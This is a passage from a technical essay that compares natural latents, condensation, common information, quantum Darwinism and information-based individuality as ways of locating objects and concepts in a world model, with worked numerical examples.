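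Having to choose parts is a serious gap for an agent whose world model is a physics simulation. Before the agent can look for a natural latent, it has to pick out regions or groups of things to serve as parts, which already requires a locator. For example, a program that could assemble two random groups of 1,000 dogs would already include most of the procedure for finding dogs.

### Small disagreements about predictions

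The agents' predictions also have to match exactly. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) describes what can happen if they don't. A channel takes in a million random bits and outputs a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output equals the input, while Bob is almost certain that the channel is broken and the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion.

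Alice's and Bob's predictions differ by only about 50 bits in KL divergence, a common measure of difference, because 50 bits of evidence would bring either of them to the other's view. But Alice's natural latent is the entire million-bit message, and Bob's is empty. Both latents are very good by the theory's standards, with errors of about a billionth of a bit. So a small KL divergence between two agents' predictions does not guarantee that their natural latents are similar.

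Some readers doubted that this is a fault. One argued that a few bits of evidence can properly change which concepts are useful, as when neuroscientists read a single decisive paper and change their whole picture of the brain. Another suggestion was that a realistic agent would keep a separate set of latents for each hypothesis, as people do, together with a probability for each hypothesis. This seems right for the channel, where Alice and Bob believe in different worlds. But it means that a designer can't conclude that an AI shares a person's concepts just because their predictions are within a few dozen bits of each other.

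Wentworth and Lorell found a partial fix. For each part, the agent draws a fresh value from the distribution it expects given all the other parts, and these values together form the latent. Alice's and Bob's latents still differ by about a million bits in what they reveal about the channel, but the two agents now agree to within about 100 bits, on average, about what any particular value of the latent would mean. The fix also works for other distributions, but the bound gets worse as the number of parts increases.

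They later proved that if a latent is natural over a mixture of several distributions, and small changes in the mixture's weights don't change its errors, it is also natural for each distribution separately. For a distribution with weight α, the error is at most 1/α times the error for the mixture. This bound is useful when the weights are comparable, as in an average of several forecasting models. But when the weight is 2⁻⁵⁰ and the mixture's error is a billionth of a bit, the bound again allows an error of about a million bits. The theorem doesn't remove the problem with tiny mixture weights, and the 2025 paper still assumes exact agreement.

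### Latents with noise in them

A looser definition of redundancy allows the latent to contain noise. It requires only that someone who knows one part learns nothing more about the latent from the other, so neither part has to determine the latent. The errors are then I(Λ;X₂|X₁) and I(Λ;X₁|X₂). If Alice adds a private dice roll to her record of heads or tails, the record still qualifies, although neither photograph shows the roll. Wentworth and Lorell call these latents stochastic and the stricter kind deterministic.

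The coin's bias fits the looser definition fairly well. It mediates exactly, and for someone who has seen one batch, a second batch of the same size removes only about half a bit of uncertainty about the bias, however long the batches are. But stochastic latents give weaker guarantees about translation, so it would help to know that a good deterministic latent exists whenever a good stochastic one does. In *$500 Bounty Problem* (April 2025), Wentworth and Lorell offered a reward for a proof. In easy cases, the agent can discard the noise. For example, if only the first bit of a latent is informative and the others are mostly random, the first bit alone should do almost as well.

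Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof in August 2025, in which the deterministic latent had at most nine times the error. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found an invalid step, and the flaw is fatal according to a correction in the online introduction to *Natural Latents*. The theorems about mediators and translation don't depend on this proof, but without it, they could no longer say that using only deterministic latents loses no generality.

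Lorell (2026), in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, has since proved the result with the help of AI models. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. For any two variables with finitely many values, there is a deterministic function Γ of the data such that

I(X₁;X₂|Γ) + H(Γ|X₁) + H(Γ|X₂) ≤ C × [I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + I(Λ;X₁|X₂) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁)]

for every stochastic latent Λ, where C is the same constant in every case. Lorell's first proof gave C = 1,771. Contributors reduced this to 698 and then 96, and one of them showed that C can't be less than 1.948. Another Lean proof covers any number of variables, with a bound that depends on how many there are.

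The size of C matters in practice. For Carol's coin, the errors of the bias add up to about 1 bit, so C = 96 guarantees a deterministic latent with at most about 96 bits of error. This guarantee is useless, because using no latent at all gives an error of only 3.9 bits. The eight bands have a total error of about 1.6 bits, which suggests that good deterministic latents exist with errors well below the proven bound. If C turned out to be 2, the bound would be about 2 bits, which is low enough to be useful for the coin.

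A stronger version of the theorem, requiring the deterministic latent to mediate at least as well as the stochastic one, is false. In the blurred photograph example, a stochastic latent could give the side in the first photograph 1% of the time and otherwise be blank. It would mediate slightly better than no latent, with very little redundancy error. A deterministic latent can't be blank at random, so any improvement in mediation would add at least 0.47 bits of redundancy error.

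### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable that contains everything several parts have in common. Most data has connections at more than one level. For instance, all the words in a story share a topic, while a noun and its verb also share a number, singular or plural. Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation* (2025) deals with systems of such latents.

Condensation starts with a list of given variables that someone might ask about. An encoding divides the information about them among several files, each with a label listing the variables it helps to explain. Anyone who asks about some of the variables has to open every file whose label mentions at least one of them. These files must contain enough information to reconstruct the answer, and the score for the question is the number of bits in them. Someone who opens a specific file always opens the more general ones above it, so each file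 counts only for the information it adds to those. The score can't be lower than the joint entropy of the variables in the question. An encoding that achieves this minimum for every possible question is a perfect condensation.

In a small example from *Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026), a fair coin chooses a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then equally likely to be "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, or "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. This makes four bits, one for the topic and one for each word. The table compares the scores of several encodings, the last of which is an ordinary compressed file.

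| Encoding | Any one word | Words 1 and 2 | Words 1 and 3 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible score | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| A topic file for all three words, plus a file for each choice | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Each word stored whole in its own file | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| A topic file for words 2 and 3 only, with word 1 stored whole | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| All four bits in one file | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

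Storing each word whole repeats the topic, so answering any question about more than one word requires reading more bits than necessary. Putting the wrong label on the topic file causes the same problem for questions that involve word 1 and another word. The single compressed file has no repetition and is as short as possible, but someone who wants only one word has to read twice as many bits as necessary.

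Demski (2026), in *Condensation and Relevance*, uses a weather diary to explain how condensation differs from compression. If each day is equally likely to be sunny, cloudy or rainy, each entry contains about 1.58 bits of information. This isn't a whole number of bits, so the best compression encodes several days together. For example, five days have 243 possible combinations, which fit in 8 bits, whereas encoding each day separately would take up to 10. But looking up Tuesday in the combined code requires decoding the other four days too. Under condensation, an encoding scores better if it keeps the answer to a common question in a small, separate place.

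### When condensations agree

Eisenstat's agreement theorem is about two perfect condensations of the same given variables. For any set of those variables, the files whose labels include the whole set contain the same information in both condensations, so either collection of files determines the other. For the three words, any perfect condensation must have the topic, or a relabelled version of it, in a file labelled with all three.

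The theorem guarantees agreement about each collection as a whole, but individual files can still differ. Suppose words 2 and 3 are either both singular or both plural, with equal probability, and word 1 is always singular. Alice has a file for words 2 and 3 that records "plural" or "singular". Bob's file has one value for plural animals or singular tools, and another for singular animals or plural tools. Given the topic file, each of these files can be worked out from the other, and both encodings have perfect scores. But without knowing the topic, Alice can't infer anything about Bob's file from hers. Most people would say Alice has the better concept, and the scores don't reflect this.

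This example also shows how condensation goes beyond natural latents. In the original version, the topic is an exact natural latent over the three words, because any one of them reveals it and they are independent given the topic. Once words 2 and 3 share a number, there is no natural latent over all three. The words are no longer independent given the topic alone, and word 1 doesn't reveal the number shared by the other two. Condensation handles this with one file for the topic and another for the number. It also keeps the private information about each word, which a natural latent leaves out.

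Perfect condensation isn't always possible. It requires each file to be recoverable from any single variable on its label. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin and a third person writes down whether the results match. Any two of these facts determine the third, but no two share any information, so there is nothing to put in a shared file. With separate files, answering a question about all three facts takes 3 bits, although the facts contain only 2 bits between them.

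*Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) proposes looser conditions, called almost perfect condensation. The number of files is limited, and a large enough sample of the variables on a file's label must nearly determine its contents. Groups of files must also be nearly independent given the broader files they share. If the labels in both encodings are also different enough from one another, the files should match one to one. Otherwise, a few files in one encoding should nearly determine each file in the other.

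Eisenstat illustrates this with a bag of dice that have unknown biases. Each given variable is the sum of one roll from each of two different dice. If every die contributes to enough of the sums, and no two dice contribute to nearly the same ones, the encoding has one file for each die's bias. He would like less artificial examples, but ordinary scenes are harder. Someone may need to see the area around a particular branch to work out the overall shape of a tree in a picture, so the file for the tree and the file for the branch aren't clearly separate.

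A random walk, in which a position moves one step up or down at random, poses a related problem. One agent might summarise the walk by recording the position halfway through, then halfway through each half, and so on. Another might divide the walk at different points. Both choices are valid, but no record in one summary exactly matches a record in the other. A few of one agent's records would still usually be enough to estimate any one of the other's, and Eisenstat hopes to extend the agreement theorem to cover cases like this.

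Tests on actual data have only begun. Kirchner scored features from small language models, including GPT-2 small, on 50,000 short pieces of text. He compared sparse autoencoders, which look for features that are rarely active, with principal component analysis, which looks for the directions of greatest variation. On artificial data with known shared concepts, the autoencoder's features got 86% of the way to the score of the true ones. They also did better than principal component analysis on the openings of children's stories. Principal component analysis did better when the shared concept was a choice among 50 words, which a few yes-or-no features for individual words describe badly. These results suggest that the score can be used to tell better encodings from worse ones. Kirchner didn't test the claim that matters most here, that two encodings with good scores contain the same concepts.

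Demski notes that condensation, like the theory of natural latents, assumes that both agents already share the given variables. He also finds a problem with the version that replaces entropy with the length of actual bit strings, which is the version closest to locating cost. A coin that lands heads 99% of the time has far less than one bit of entropy per flip, but recording one flip still takes a whole bit. A file for the bias therefore saves nothing if each flip is a separate variable. With bundles of 1,000 flips, each bundle takes about 80 bits instead of 1,000, and the file becomes worthwhile. Whether the bias counts as a concept would then depend on how someone bundled the flips. Demski suggests using symbols whose lengths can be fractions of a bit, but he hasn't worked out the details.

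## Mutual information and redundant records as tests for objects

Natural latents and condensation both start from parts that someone has already chosen. An agent with only a physics simulation needs a test it can apply to any region, and the simplest one uses mutual information. A region counts as an object if its state reveals a lot about its surroundings, or about its own state a little later. A strawberry meets both criteria, since a photograph of the plate shows it and its state tonight predicts its state tomorrow well. An equal volume of air scores lower because its molecules soon mix with the surrounding air.

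This test is too permissive. Adding variables to a region can never lower its mutual information with anything else, since I(X,Y;Z) = I(X;Z) + I(Y;Z|X) and the last term is never negative. The strawberry and the plate together therefore score at least as high as the strawberry alone, and the kitchen scores at least as high as that pair. The whole world, or a latent variable that is a copy of everything, gets the top score.

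The score also ignores how many places hold the information. If a thousand cameras photograph one coin toss, the pictures together share 1 bit with the toss, the same as a single picture would. A region with a thousand random details, each recorded in a different place, shares 1,000 bits with its surroundings. The test therefore ranks many obscure details far above one fact that anybody could check.

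One fix is to add up the latent's mutual information with each part of the world separately. The side the coin landed on then gets 1 bit from each of the thousand photographs, while a speck of grain in one photograph gets at most 1 bit in total. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable*, an online post, shows that among latents that are functions of the data and have the same entropy, the one with the largest sum best satisfies both natural latent conditions, with the smallest mediation error and the smallest total redundancy error. Without a limit on entropy, the copy of everything again has the largest sum, and raising or lowering the limit trades one kind of error for the other.

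### Common information

Information theorists had already looked for better measures of what two variables share. Gács and Körner proposed one in 1973, and Wyner proposed another in 1975. *Separable Computation of Information Measures* (2025) gives compact definitions of both.

Gács–Körner common information is the entropy of the most detailed variable that someone could work out exactly from X alone and also from Y alone:

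C_GK = max H(f(X)), over functions f and g for which f(X) always equals g(Y)

Wyner's common information is the least information that a variable W can contain about X and Y together while making them independent:

C_W = min I(W;X,Y), over variables W for which I(X;Y|W) = 0

In terms of natural latents, the Gács–Körner measure is the size of the largest exactly redundant latent, and Wyner's measure is the size of the smallest exact mediator. Mutual information is always at least the Gács–Körner measure and at most Wyner's.

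In a variant of the earlier example, the two photographs of a fair coin toss sometimes disagree about which side landed up. The Wyner figures below come from a formula in *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case* (2019), and the others follow from the definitions.

| How often the photographs disagree | Gács–Körner (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Wyner (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 | 1 |
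| 1% of the time | 0 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 10% of the time | 0 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| 50% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three columns agree in the first and last rows. According to *Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (2017), each of the two measures equals the mutual information exactly when X and Y are independent given the part they have in common. This is the condition for an exact natural latent. In the last row, the photographs are unrelated, so that latent is empty.

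The Gács–Körner measure falls from 1 bit to 0 if the records can disagree at all, so it is nearly useless for real objects, whose records almost never match perfectly. Wyner's measure changes smoothly. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) states that its excess over mutual information is at most δ exactly when some perfect mediator has a total redundancy error of at most δ, using the looser kind of redundancy that allows noise. The excess is 0.34 bits for photographs that disagree 10% of the time. It is 0.07 bits for photographs that disagree 1% of the time, so a very nearly natural latent exists in that case.

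Both measures also arise in a communication problem, where a sender must get X to one person and Y to another using one shared channel and a private channel for each. *The Lossy Common Information of Correlated Sources* (2014) explains that Wyner's measure is the least the shared channel must carry if the total sent over all three channels is as small as possible. The Gács–Körner measure is the most the shared channel can carry if neither person receives more than they need. A perfect condensation of two variables has to meet both requirements, which is possible only when the two measures are equal.

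*The Common Information of N Dependent Random Variables* (2010) extends Wyner's measure to any number of variables. For a thousand clear photographs of one coin toss, common information is still 1 bit. It measures how much information the photographs share, so we need a separate count of how many photographs share it.

### Quantum Darwinism

The physicist Wojciech Zurek and his colleagues use such a count to explain how everyday facts arise from quantum mechanics. A quantum object can be in a superposition, a combination of two states such as being here and being there. Light and air interact differently with each position, and this quickly makes the superposition undetectable in practice. Physicists call this process decoherence and the states that survive it pointer states. A grain of dust's pointer states have fairly definite positions.

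Quantum Darwinism is the proposal that pointer states become objective facts because the environment comes to hold many copies of the information about them. *Observation of Quantum Darwinism and the Origin of Classicality with Superconducting Circuits* (Zhu, Salice and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two people photographing the same tree. Their cameras absorb different photons, but both pictures show the tree in the same place, and neither photographer disturbs it.

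Riedel and Zurek (2010), in *Quantum Darwinism in an Everyday Environment*, define the number of copies as follows. Let H_S be the entropy of the object, and let f_δ be the smallest fraction of the environment that gives an observer all but a share δ of those bits. The redundancy count is

R_δ = 1 / f_δ

If 2% of the photons are enough to learn 90% of the information, then R_0.1 = 50, because fifty observers could each take a separate 2%.

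Physicists plot the mutual information between the object and a fragment of the environment against the fragment's size. The values below come from Riedel and Zurek's formula for a grain that is equally likely to be in either of two places. They apply after light has been falling on the grain for 100 decoherence times. One decoherence time is roughly how long the light takes to destroy the grain's superposition.

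| Share of the photons sampled | Information about the grain's position (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.72 |
| 2% | 0.90 |
| 5% | 0.995 |
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 95% | 1.005 |
| 99% | 1.28 |
| 100% | 2.00 |

The curve rises steeply, stays almost flat at 1 bit and rises again at the end. On this plateau, extra photons only confirm what the observer already knows. The second bit is a purely quantum correlation, which an observer can detect only by capturing nearly the whole environment. Before decoherence, the curve is a low, straight slope because each photon adds a little new information. *Emergence of the Classical from within the Quantum Universe* (2021) notes that the curve also has no plateau if the object and environment are in a randomly chosen joint state. A high redundancy count therefore rules out far more joint states than high mutual information does.

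### Sunlight on a grain of dust

Riedel and Zurek calculated the count for a small sphere lit from one direction, by light with a range of wavelengths like that from a hot body. They assumed that the photons don't interact with one another and that the sphere is too heavy to recoil. Under these assumptions, the count grows steadily. With δ = 0.1, the photons gain one more record about every two decoherence times, and with δ = 0.01, about every four. For a grain one micrometre across in sunlight, they estimated 100 million records in the first microsecond.

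If the light arrives equally from every direction, decoherence is still fast, but the count never reaches one. The record of the grain's position is in the directions of the scattered photons, and scattering can't record anything there if those directions are already completely random. Riedel and Zurek regard perfectly even light as very unnatural, and expect ordinary uneven light to reduce the count only modestly.

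The figure of 100 million is rough, because the formula assumes a grain much smaller than the wavelength of the light, and a one-micrometre grain isn't. *Classical Branch Structure from Spatial Redundancy in a Many-Body Wavefunction* (Riedel, 2016) still relies on records in the millions when discussing ordinary measurements. *Redundant Records of the Past* (Strasberg, 2026) makes the more serious criticism that, for very small objects, the information is in tiny shifts in the phase of the light, which the human eye can't detect. An object wider than a hair reflects light in the ordinary way, so anyone can see where it is. Strasberg concludes that redundancy is necessary for objectivity but not sufficient, since people also have to be able to read the records.

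The calculation also suggests that the number of records is a poor guide to what an agent should value. A speck of dust leaves 100 million records of its position in a microsecond, yet hardly anyone cares where it is. For very small grains, the rate is proportional to the sixth power of the radius, so a grain twice as wide produces records 64 times as fast. The count separates things people can see from things they can't, but among visible things it mostly reflects size and lighting.

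### A test with nine qubits

Zhu and colleagues measured the plateau on a superconducting quantum processor. The object was a single qubit, the quantum version of a bit, which began in an equal superposition of 0 and 1. Four other qubits served as the environment, and a gate rotated each one only if the object was 1. Another four qubits could then disturb the environment. The team varied the strength of the gates, reconstructed the full quantum state from measurements, and repeated everything five times.

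At the setting where the gates copy perfectly and the disturbance switches off, one environment qubit had about 1 bit of mutual information with the object, equal to the object's whole entropy, and two or three qubits had no more. All four had about 1.83 bits, compared with 2 in theory. The plateau persisted under small departures from this setting. A second experiment used randomly chosen gates, with two qubits as the object and ten as the environment. As the team included more environment qubits, the object's possible states clustered more tightly around the two pointer states. For this larger system, they calculated the mutual information numerically instead of measuring it.

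These results confirm the mathematics on real hardware, but they don't show how common redundant records are in nature, because the team built the gates to make copies. Strasberg points out that very few natural systems interact so neatly, and that the strict version of quantum Darwinism conflicts with how most large systems settle into thermal equilibrium. Even where records form, they may not last. *Consensus About Classical Reality in a Quantum Universe* (2025) describes a model in which the number of records grows and then falls as the parts of the environment interact and scramble the information they hold.

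### When records are not independent

A plateau in mutual information can be misleading because this measure alone does not distinguish ordinary records from quantum correlations, according to *Environment Alignment and Redundant Record Formation in Imperfect-CNOT Quantum Darwinism* (2026). The paper instead uses Holevo information, which measures how much a fragment can reveal about the pointer state.

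Strasberg describes a different problem, which would also arise without quantum mechanics. If a million qubits all give the same reading, and that reading is wrong about the original event 1% of the time, each qubit alone provides 0.92 bits about the event. A count that tolerates a 10% loss would therefore include all of them. But checking more qubits doesn't reduce the chance of error, because when one is wrong, they all are.

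The natural latent conditions handle this case differently. In the ideal form of quantum Darwinism, each fragment reveals the pointer state, and the fragments are independent given that state, so it meets the definition of a natural latent over the fragments. For the million qubits, however, the event is not an exact natural latent, because the qubits still agree with one another when they are wrong. The natural latent is their shared reading, which corresponds to the newspaper report.

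Many records also concern things that no longer exist. Dinosaur bones are evidence of dinosaurs, and the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, shows what the universe was like over 13 billion years ago. The usual definitions of redundancy miss these cases because they compare an object and its environment at the same moment. Strasberg's version measures the information that present records contain about a past event, which doesn't need to have been copied many times. For example, by one estimate that he cites, between one in 16,000 and one in 80 million *Tyrannosaurus rex* individuals left a fossil that people have found.

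### The objection that the split is assumed

To count records, someone must first separate the object from its environment. Kastner (2014), in *Comment on "Quantum Darwinism, Decoherence, and the Randomness of Quantum Jumps"*, calls the programme "fatally circular" for this reason. The calculations begin with a grain and photons that are uncorrelated with it and with each other. People choose this division because they already see separate grains and photons. Without this prior division, Kastner argues, quantum mechanics doesn't single out any division, and the pointer states don't appear. Kastner compares this to Boltzmann's attempt to derive the irreversibility of heat from reversible laws, which succeeded only because he had assumed a kind of molecular disorder.

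The description of the method is accurate. *Environment as a Witness*, one of the founding papers, assumes a natural division of the environment into parts, and so does Strasberg.

Riedel's 2016 paper offers a reply that assumes much less, only that the world consists of many small sites in space. Without picking out an object beforehand, Riedel considers every fact that has matching records in several separate regions and asks whether all these facts could be definite together. Having many records doesn't guarantee this. In the Shor code, which protects quantum data against errors, two facts that can't both be definite can each have any number of records. But those records are spread out and interleaved, so each record of one fact overlaps every record of the other.

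Riedel proves that this kind of overlap is the only obstacle. If no two records of one fact together touch all the records of another, the facts are compatible, and they divide the quantum state into branches in which each fact is definite. We can ensure this by choosing a length and counting only facts that have at least three records, each small enough to fit in a sphere of that radius and at least that far from the others. Riedel suggests about 20 centimetres, which would cover everything that several human brains could record. *Classical branches and entanglement structure in the wavefunction of cosmological fluctuations* (2017) applies the idea to a field in the early universe, where short waves in many separate regions record the pattern of the long ones.

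The reply is incomplete because Riedel's theorem covers perfect records, and he has no fundamental reason for choosing one length over another. Some physicists hope to derive the division into parts from the energy levels alone, a programme that *Causality from the spectrum* (2026) calls quantum mereology. *Comment on "On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory"* (2026) argues that the division does follow, but only once someone has specified the observable quantities.

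An agent already has the one thing that Riedel assumes if its world model gives the state of every field at every point. The objection is therefore much weaker for such an agent than for a theory of all physics. But the agent gets only well-recorded facts, such as that there is something red at a certain spot, and it still has to group them into objects.

### Individuals as things that persist

Biologists face the grouping problem with ant colonies, viruses and microbes, which have no obvious boundary. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, propose that an individual is whatever carries information from its own past into its future. They divide the variables into a system S and an environment E, and calculate three quantities from one step to the next:

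- organismal individuality, I(S_next; S_now), which is how well the system predicts itself
- colonial individuality, I(S_next; S_now | E_now), which is how much the system adds for someone who already knows the environment
- environmental determination, I(S_next; E_now | S_now), which is how much the environment adds for someone who already knows the system

The differences are easiest to see in cases where the system and the environment each hold one random bit. These cases are constructed here from the definitions.

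| The system's next state | Organismal | Colonial | Environmental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as its present state, in a changing environment | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A copy of an environment that never changes, like the shadow of a statue | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A copy of an environment that changes at random | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Whether its present state matches a randomly changing environment | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The shadow's current state predicts its future state as well as a true memory would, and only the colonial measure shows that this predictability comes from the statue. An agent that tested for persistence with the organismal measure alone would therefore accept shadows as readily as statues.

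Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that neither individuality measure ever falls as the system grows. To find exact boundaries, they would need to add a penalty for size, and they leave the choice of penalty open. The search is also large. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* notes that n variables can be divided into system and environment in 2ⁿ − 2 ways, which is about 10³⁰ for a hundred variables.

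Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025), in *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, adjusted each group's score for the number of species in it. At each mutation rate, they ran 10,000 simulations of evolving species that helped or harmed one another. At low mutation rates, groups of three to nine species scored higher than single species, and groups of five or six scored highest. At rates of 0.042 and 0.045, single species scored highest, and above about 0.05 no stable species remained. The natural unit therefore changed with the mutation rate, although a different adjustment for size might have changed which groups scored highest.

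All these scores depend on probabilities. A boulder whose state could not have been otherwise has zero entropy, so it gets no credit for lasting a million years. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, avoids this by using program length for the actual contents of a region, together with experiments on the simulation. The setting is a cellular automaton, a grid like the Game of Life. To find what has become of a pattern, one changes the pattern in many ways and looks for a later region where the changes show up. That region must meet four conditions:

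- a short program can locate it, given the rule, the original region and everything around it
- its contents nearly determine what the change was, for at least three quarters of the possible changes
- it is connected, so that it doesn't fall into parts that cannot affect each other in one step
- it is close to the smallest region that meets the other conditions

The first condition, a locating cost, excludes scattered cells that happen to hold the right information. The last condition excludes the whole area the pattern could have influenced, which is easy to describe but far too big.

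The experiments are necessary because information alone can't distinguish two exact copies. Doubrovinski constructs two automata that produce identical histories, each with the same pattern in two places. In one, the copies can't affect each other, while in the other, a change to the first copy later affects the second. Because the histories are identical, an observer can discover this difference only by changing the first copy.

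Doubrovinski also proves that under one simple rule, a square pattern with sides of q cells becomes four separate individuals within q steps. No one has yet proved anything comparable for a realistic physics, let alone for a strawberry. The program that finds a descendant receives the original's position as input, so its length measures how much information it takes to follow an object that someone has already found.

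## Where cheap location and natural abstraction agree and where they part

A program can find something from scratch more easily when the world holds many copies of the information it needs. Natural latents also depend on copies, since it must be possible to infer the latent from each part of the world alone. This is some reason to expect that things with a low locating cost will also make good concepts. But locating cost is the length of a program, while a natural latent is a pattern in a probability distribution. Something can have a low locating cost without being a natural latent, or be a natural latent with a high locating cost.

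### How much extra records save

In the toy world of about a million cells and a million steps, pointing to one cell at one step takes 40 bits. If a program has to report which side a coin in this world landed on, it must give the right answer in every history the agent considers possible. Otherwise, "print heads" would be the shortest pointer to any coin that landed heads. If the result is always in one particular cell at one particular step, the program needs that 40-bit address. If 64 addresses always hold the result, the program can use any of them.

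The program can point to any of the 64 records, so it can use a shorter address. When the records are evenly spaced, the first sixty-fourth of the history contains one of them, and an address within that part takes 34 bits. When they are irregularly spaced, the program can include a short routine that turns each 34-bit code into a random-looking 40-bit address. One address in 2³⁴ leads to a record, so on average one of the 2³⁴ codes works. The chance that at least one works is about 63%, or 98% with 36-bit codes.

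Having n records generally shortens the address by up to log₂ n bits, so 64 records generally save at most 6 bits. Larger savings are possible but unlikely. Only about one address in 65,000 has a description 16 bits shorter than usual, so the chance that at least one of 64 randomly placed records has such an address is about one in a thousand.

Counting all the programs instead of only the shortest gives the same answer. *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* argues that a function can also be simple because many programs compute it. Here, 64 programs of 40 bits have a combined weight of 64 × 2⁻⁴⁰, or 2⁻³⁴, which is the weight of one 34-bit program. The coding theorem, which Hu (2025) states for finite strings in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, gives the general result that the length of the shortest program differs by at most a constant from the length that the combined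 weight implies.

Extra copies of a fact save few of the bits needed to locate it, because the saving grows only with the logarithm of the number of copies. Sunlight makes 100 million records of a dust grain's position in a microsecond, and these save about 27 bits. Locating a region the size of a strawberry takes 84 fewer bits than locating one the size of an atom, and a fact in a single atom would need about 2 × 10²⁵ copies to save that much.

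Even this saving requires one short decoder that can read all the records. Suppose the 64 records of the toss include a photograph, a diary entry and somebody's memory. Each needs a different decoder, and the lengths of those decoders probably differ by far more than 6 bits. The program would use whichever record takes the fewest bits to find and read, and the other 63 would hardly affect its length.

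The two criteria agree best on large, uniform things. If every cell of a block shows the block's colour, a block of 2¹⁰ cells that lasts for 2¹⁰ steps contains 2²⁰ records of that colour, all in the same format. This saves 20 bits, which is the earlier saving from the block's size and duration counted differently. A program that only has to report the colour doesn't need to find the block's edges. The colour is also a natural latent if the cells have nothing else in common.

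*A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* gives a similar example, a picture of two red squares on a black background. A good program for the picture would have one part for the overall layout, one for the concept of a red square and one for each particular square. Producing a single red pixel requires the layout, the concept and the part for the square that contains it. Producing that entire square requires the same parts, so it takes no more bits than producing one of its pixels.

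Arbitrary collections also fail both criteria. The scatter of 1,024 cells takes about 11,700 bits to locate, and if its members share nothing, their natural latent is empty.

### Cheap to locate but recorded nowhere

The cell at the origin is the simplest case where the criteria give different results. Specifying "cell 0 at step 0" takes only a few bits, because the numbering starts there. If it takes 5 bits, the locating-cost prior gives this cell about 34 billion times the weight of a typical cell. But the cell's state could be a coin toss that affects nothing else, in which case observing it would give no information about the rest of the world.

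This advantage comes entirely from the numbering. If the modeller had started counting somewhere else, another cell would have had it. A designer could ban absolute coordinates, but that would still leave landmarks such as the densest point.

Another example, parity, doesn't depend on the numbering. The parity of a row is whether it has an odd or even number of cells in state 1. A short loop can compute this for any row, so it takes very few bits. But if the cells are independent fair coin tosses, someone who has seen all but one of them can still only guess the parity, so no small part of the world reveals anything about it. Hu uses parity as a model for concepts because any missing piece can be worked out from all the others together. Natural latents are much more demanding, since any one piece has to be enough.

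Examples can exclude candidates like these, but the number needed depends on the length of the target's program. Each yes-or-no example removes about half of the functions unrelated to the target. There are fewer than 2ᴸ programs shorter than L bits, so removing all the unrelated ones takes roughly L varied examples. A target that takes 1,000 bits to locate would need about 1,000 examples. Those examples would still not exclude functions that usually agree with the target, such as whether an object came from a strawberry farm.

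### Natural but expensive to locate

The opposite failure is a natural latent that only a very long program can read. Suppose two tables each assign a random bit to every 20-bit input, so each table has 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries. A fair coin sets a hidden bit. A machine then picks X₁ at random from the inputs to which the first table assigns that bit, and picks X₂ the same way from the second table.

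Anyone with the first table can work out the hidden bit from X₁, and anyone with the second can work it out from X₂, so the redundancy error is zero. The machine makes the two picks separately, so X₁ and X₂ are independent given the bit, and the mediation error is zero too. The hidden bit is therefore an exact natural latent, whereas temperature and species are only approximate ones.

The decoder is essentially a copy of one of the tables. A counting argument that Hu repeats shows that at most a fraction 2⁻ᶜ of strings can be shortened by more than c bits, so all but about one in a million random tables need a decoder of at least 1,048,556 bits. Even a decoder that is right for only 90% of inputs takes about 557,000 bits. The locating-cost prior would give far more weight to an arbitrary cell, which takes only 40 bits.

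Wentworth and Lorell put no limit on how complicated the decoder can be. This suits their purpose because an agent can discover the hidden bit by watching the machine. Each pair shows that two inputs go with the same bit. After five million pairs, about 99% of the inputs belong to one of two large linked groups, and the hidden bit is which group an input belongs to. The agent has then learned the million bits from data, without anyone writing them into a program.

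### Where the million bits go

A supporter of the claim could reply that the hidden bit does have a short description, "the natural latent of this distribution". A program can find the blocks in the probability table for X₁ and X₂ and report which one contains the observed pair. The program might be a few hundred bits long, and it would work for every distribution with an exact natural latent.

The reply is correct for an agent that already has the distribution. But the distribution includes the contents of both tables, so describing it takes about 2.1 million bits, twice as many as the decoder it replaces. Hu gives the general rule as K(x) ≤ −log₂ P(x) + K(P), up to small terms, where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. Describing data x using a model P takes K(P) bits for the model itself. Treating the model as given leaves those bits out of the locating cost, but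 they still have to come from somewhere.

The reply also leaves little for locating cost to measure. If one short program finds the natural latent of any distribution, all natural latents have about the same locating cost, apart from the bits needed to specify which parts of the world X₁ and X₂ are. In the toy world, naming two cells takes up to 80 bits, whether they share a coin toss, a colour or nothing.

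If an agent has a complete physics simulation, its program can instead find the machine that picks X₁ and X₂ and read the tables from it, since the machine must contain them in some form. If the machine is the size of a cup, its address takes about 280 bits, and the program also needs a routine for reading its memory. The program doesn't need to include the million bits of tables, because they are already in the simulated state of the world. This makes the hidden bit a much weaker counterexample, unless the machine no longer exists and the program can't look back in time.

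The program could instead simulate the machine five million times and work out the two groups from the results. That program would be short but would take a huge amount of computing time, which description length doesn't measure. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) describes a related paradox. A deterministic process can't meaningfully increase either entropy or shortest program length, yet people use deterministic pseudorandom generators to produce randomness. Similarly, a designer could replace the random tables with a cipher and a 128-bit key. The decoder would shrink to the cipher and the key, but a person without the key would find the bit no easier to read.

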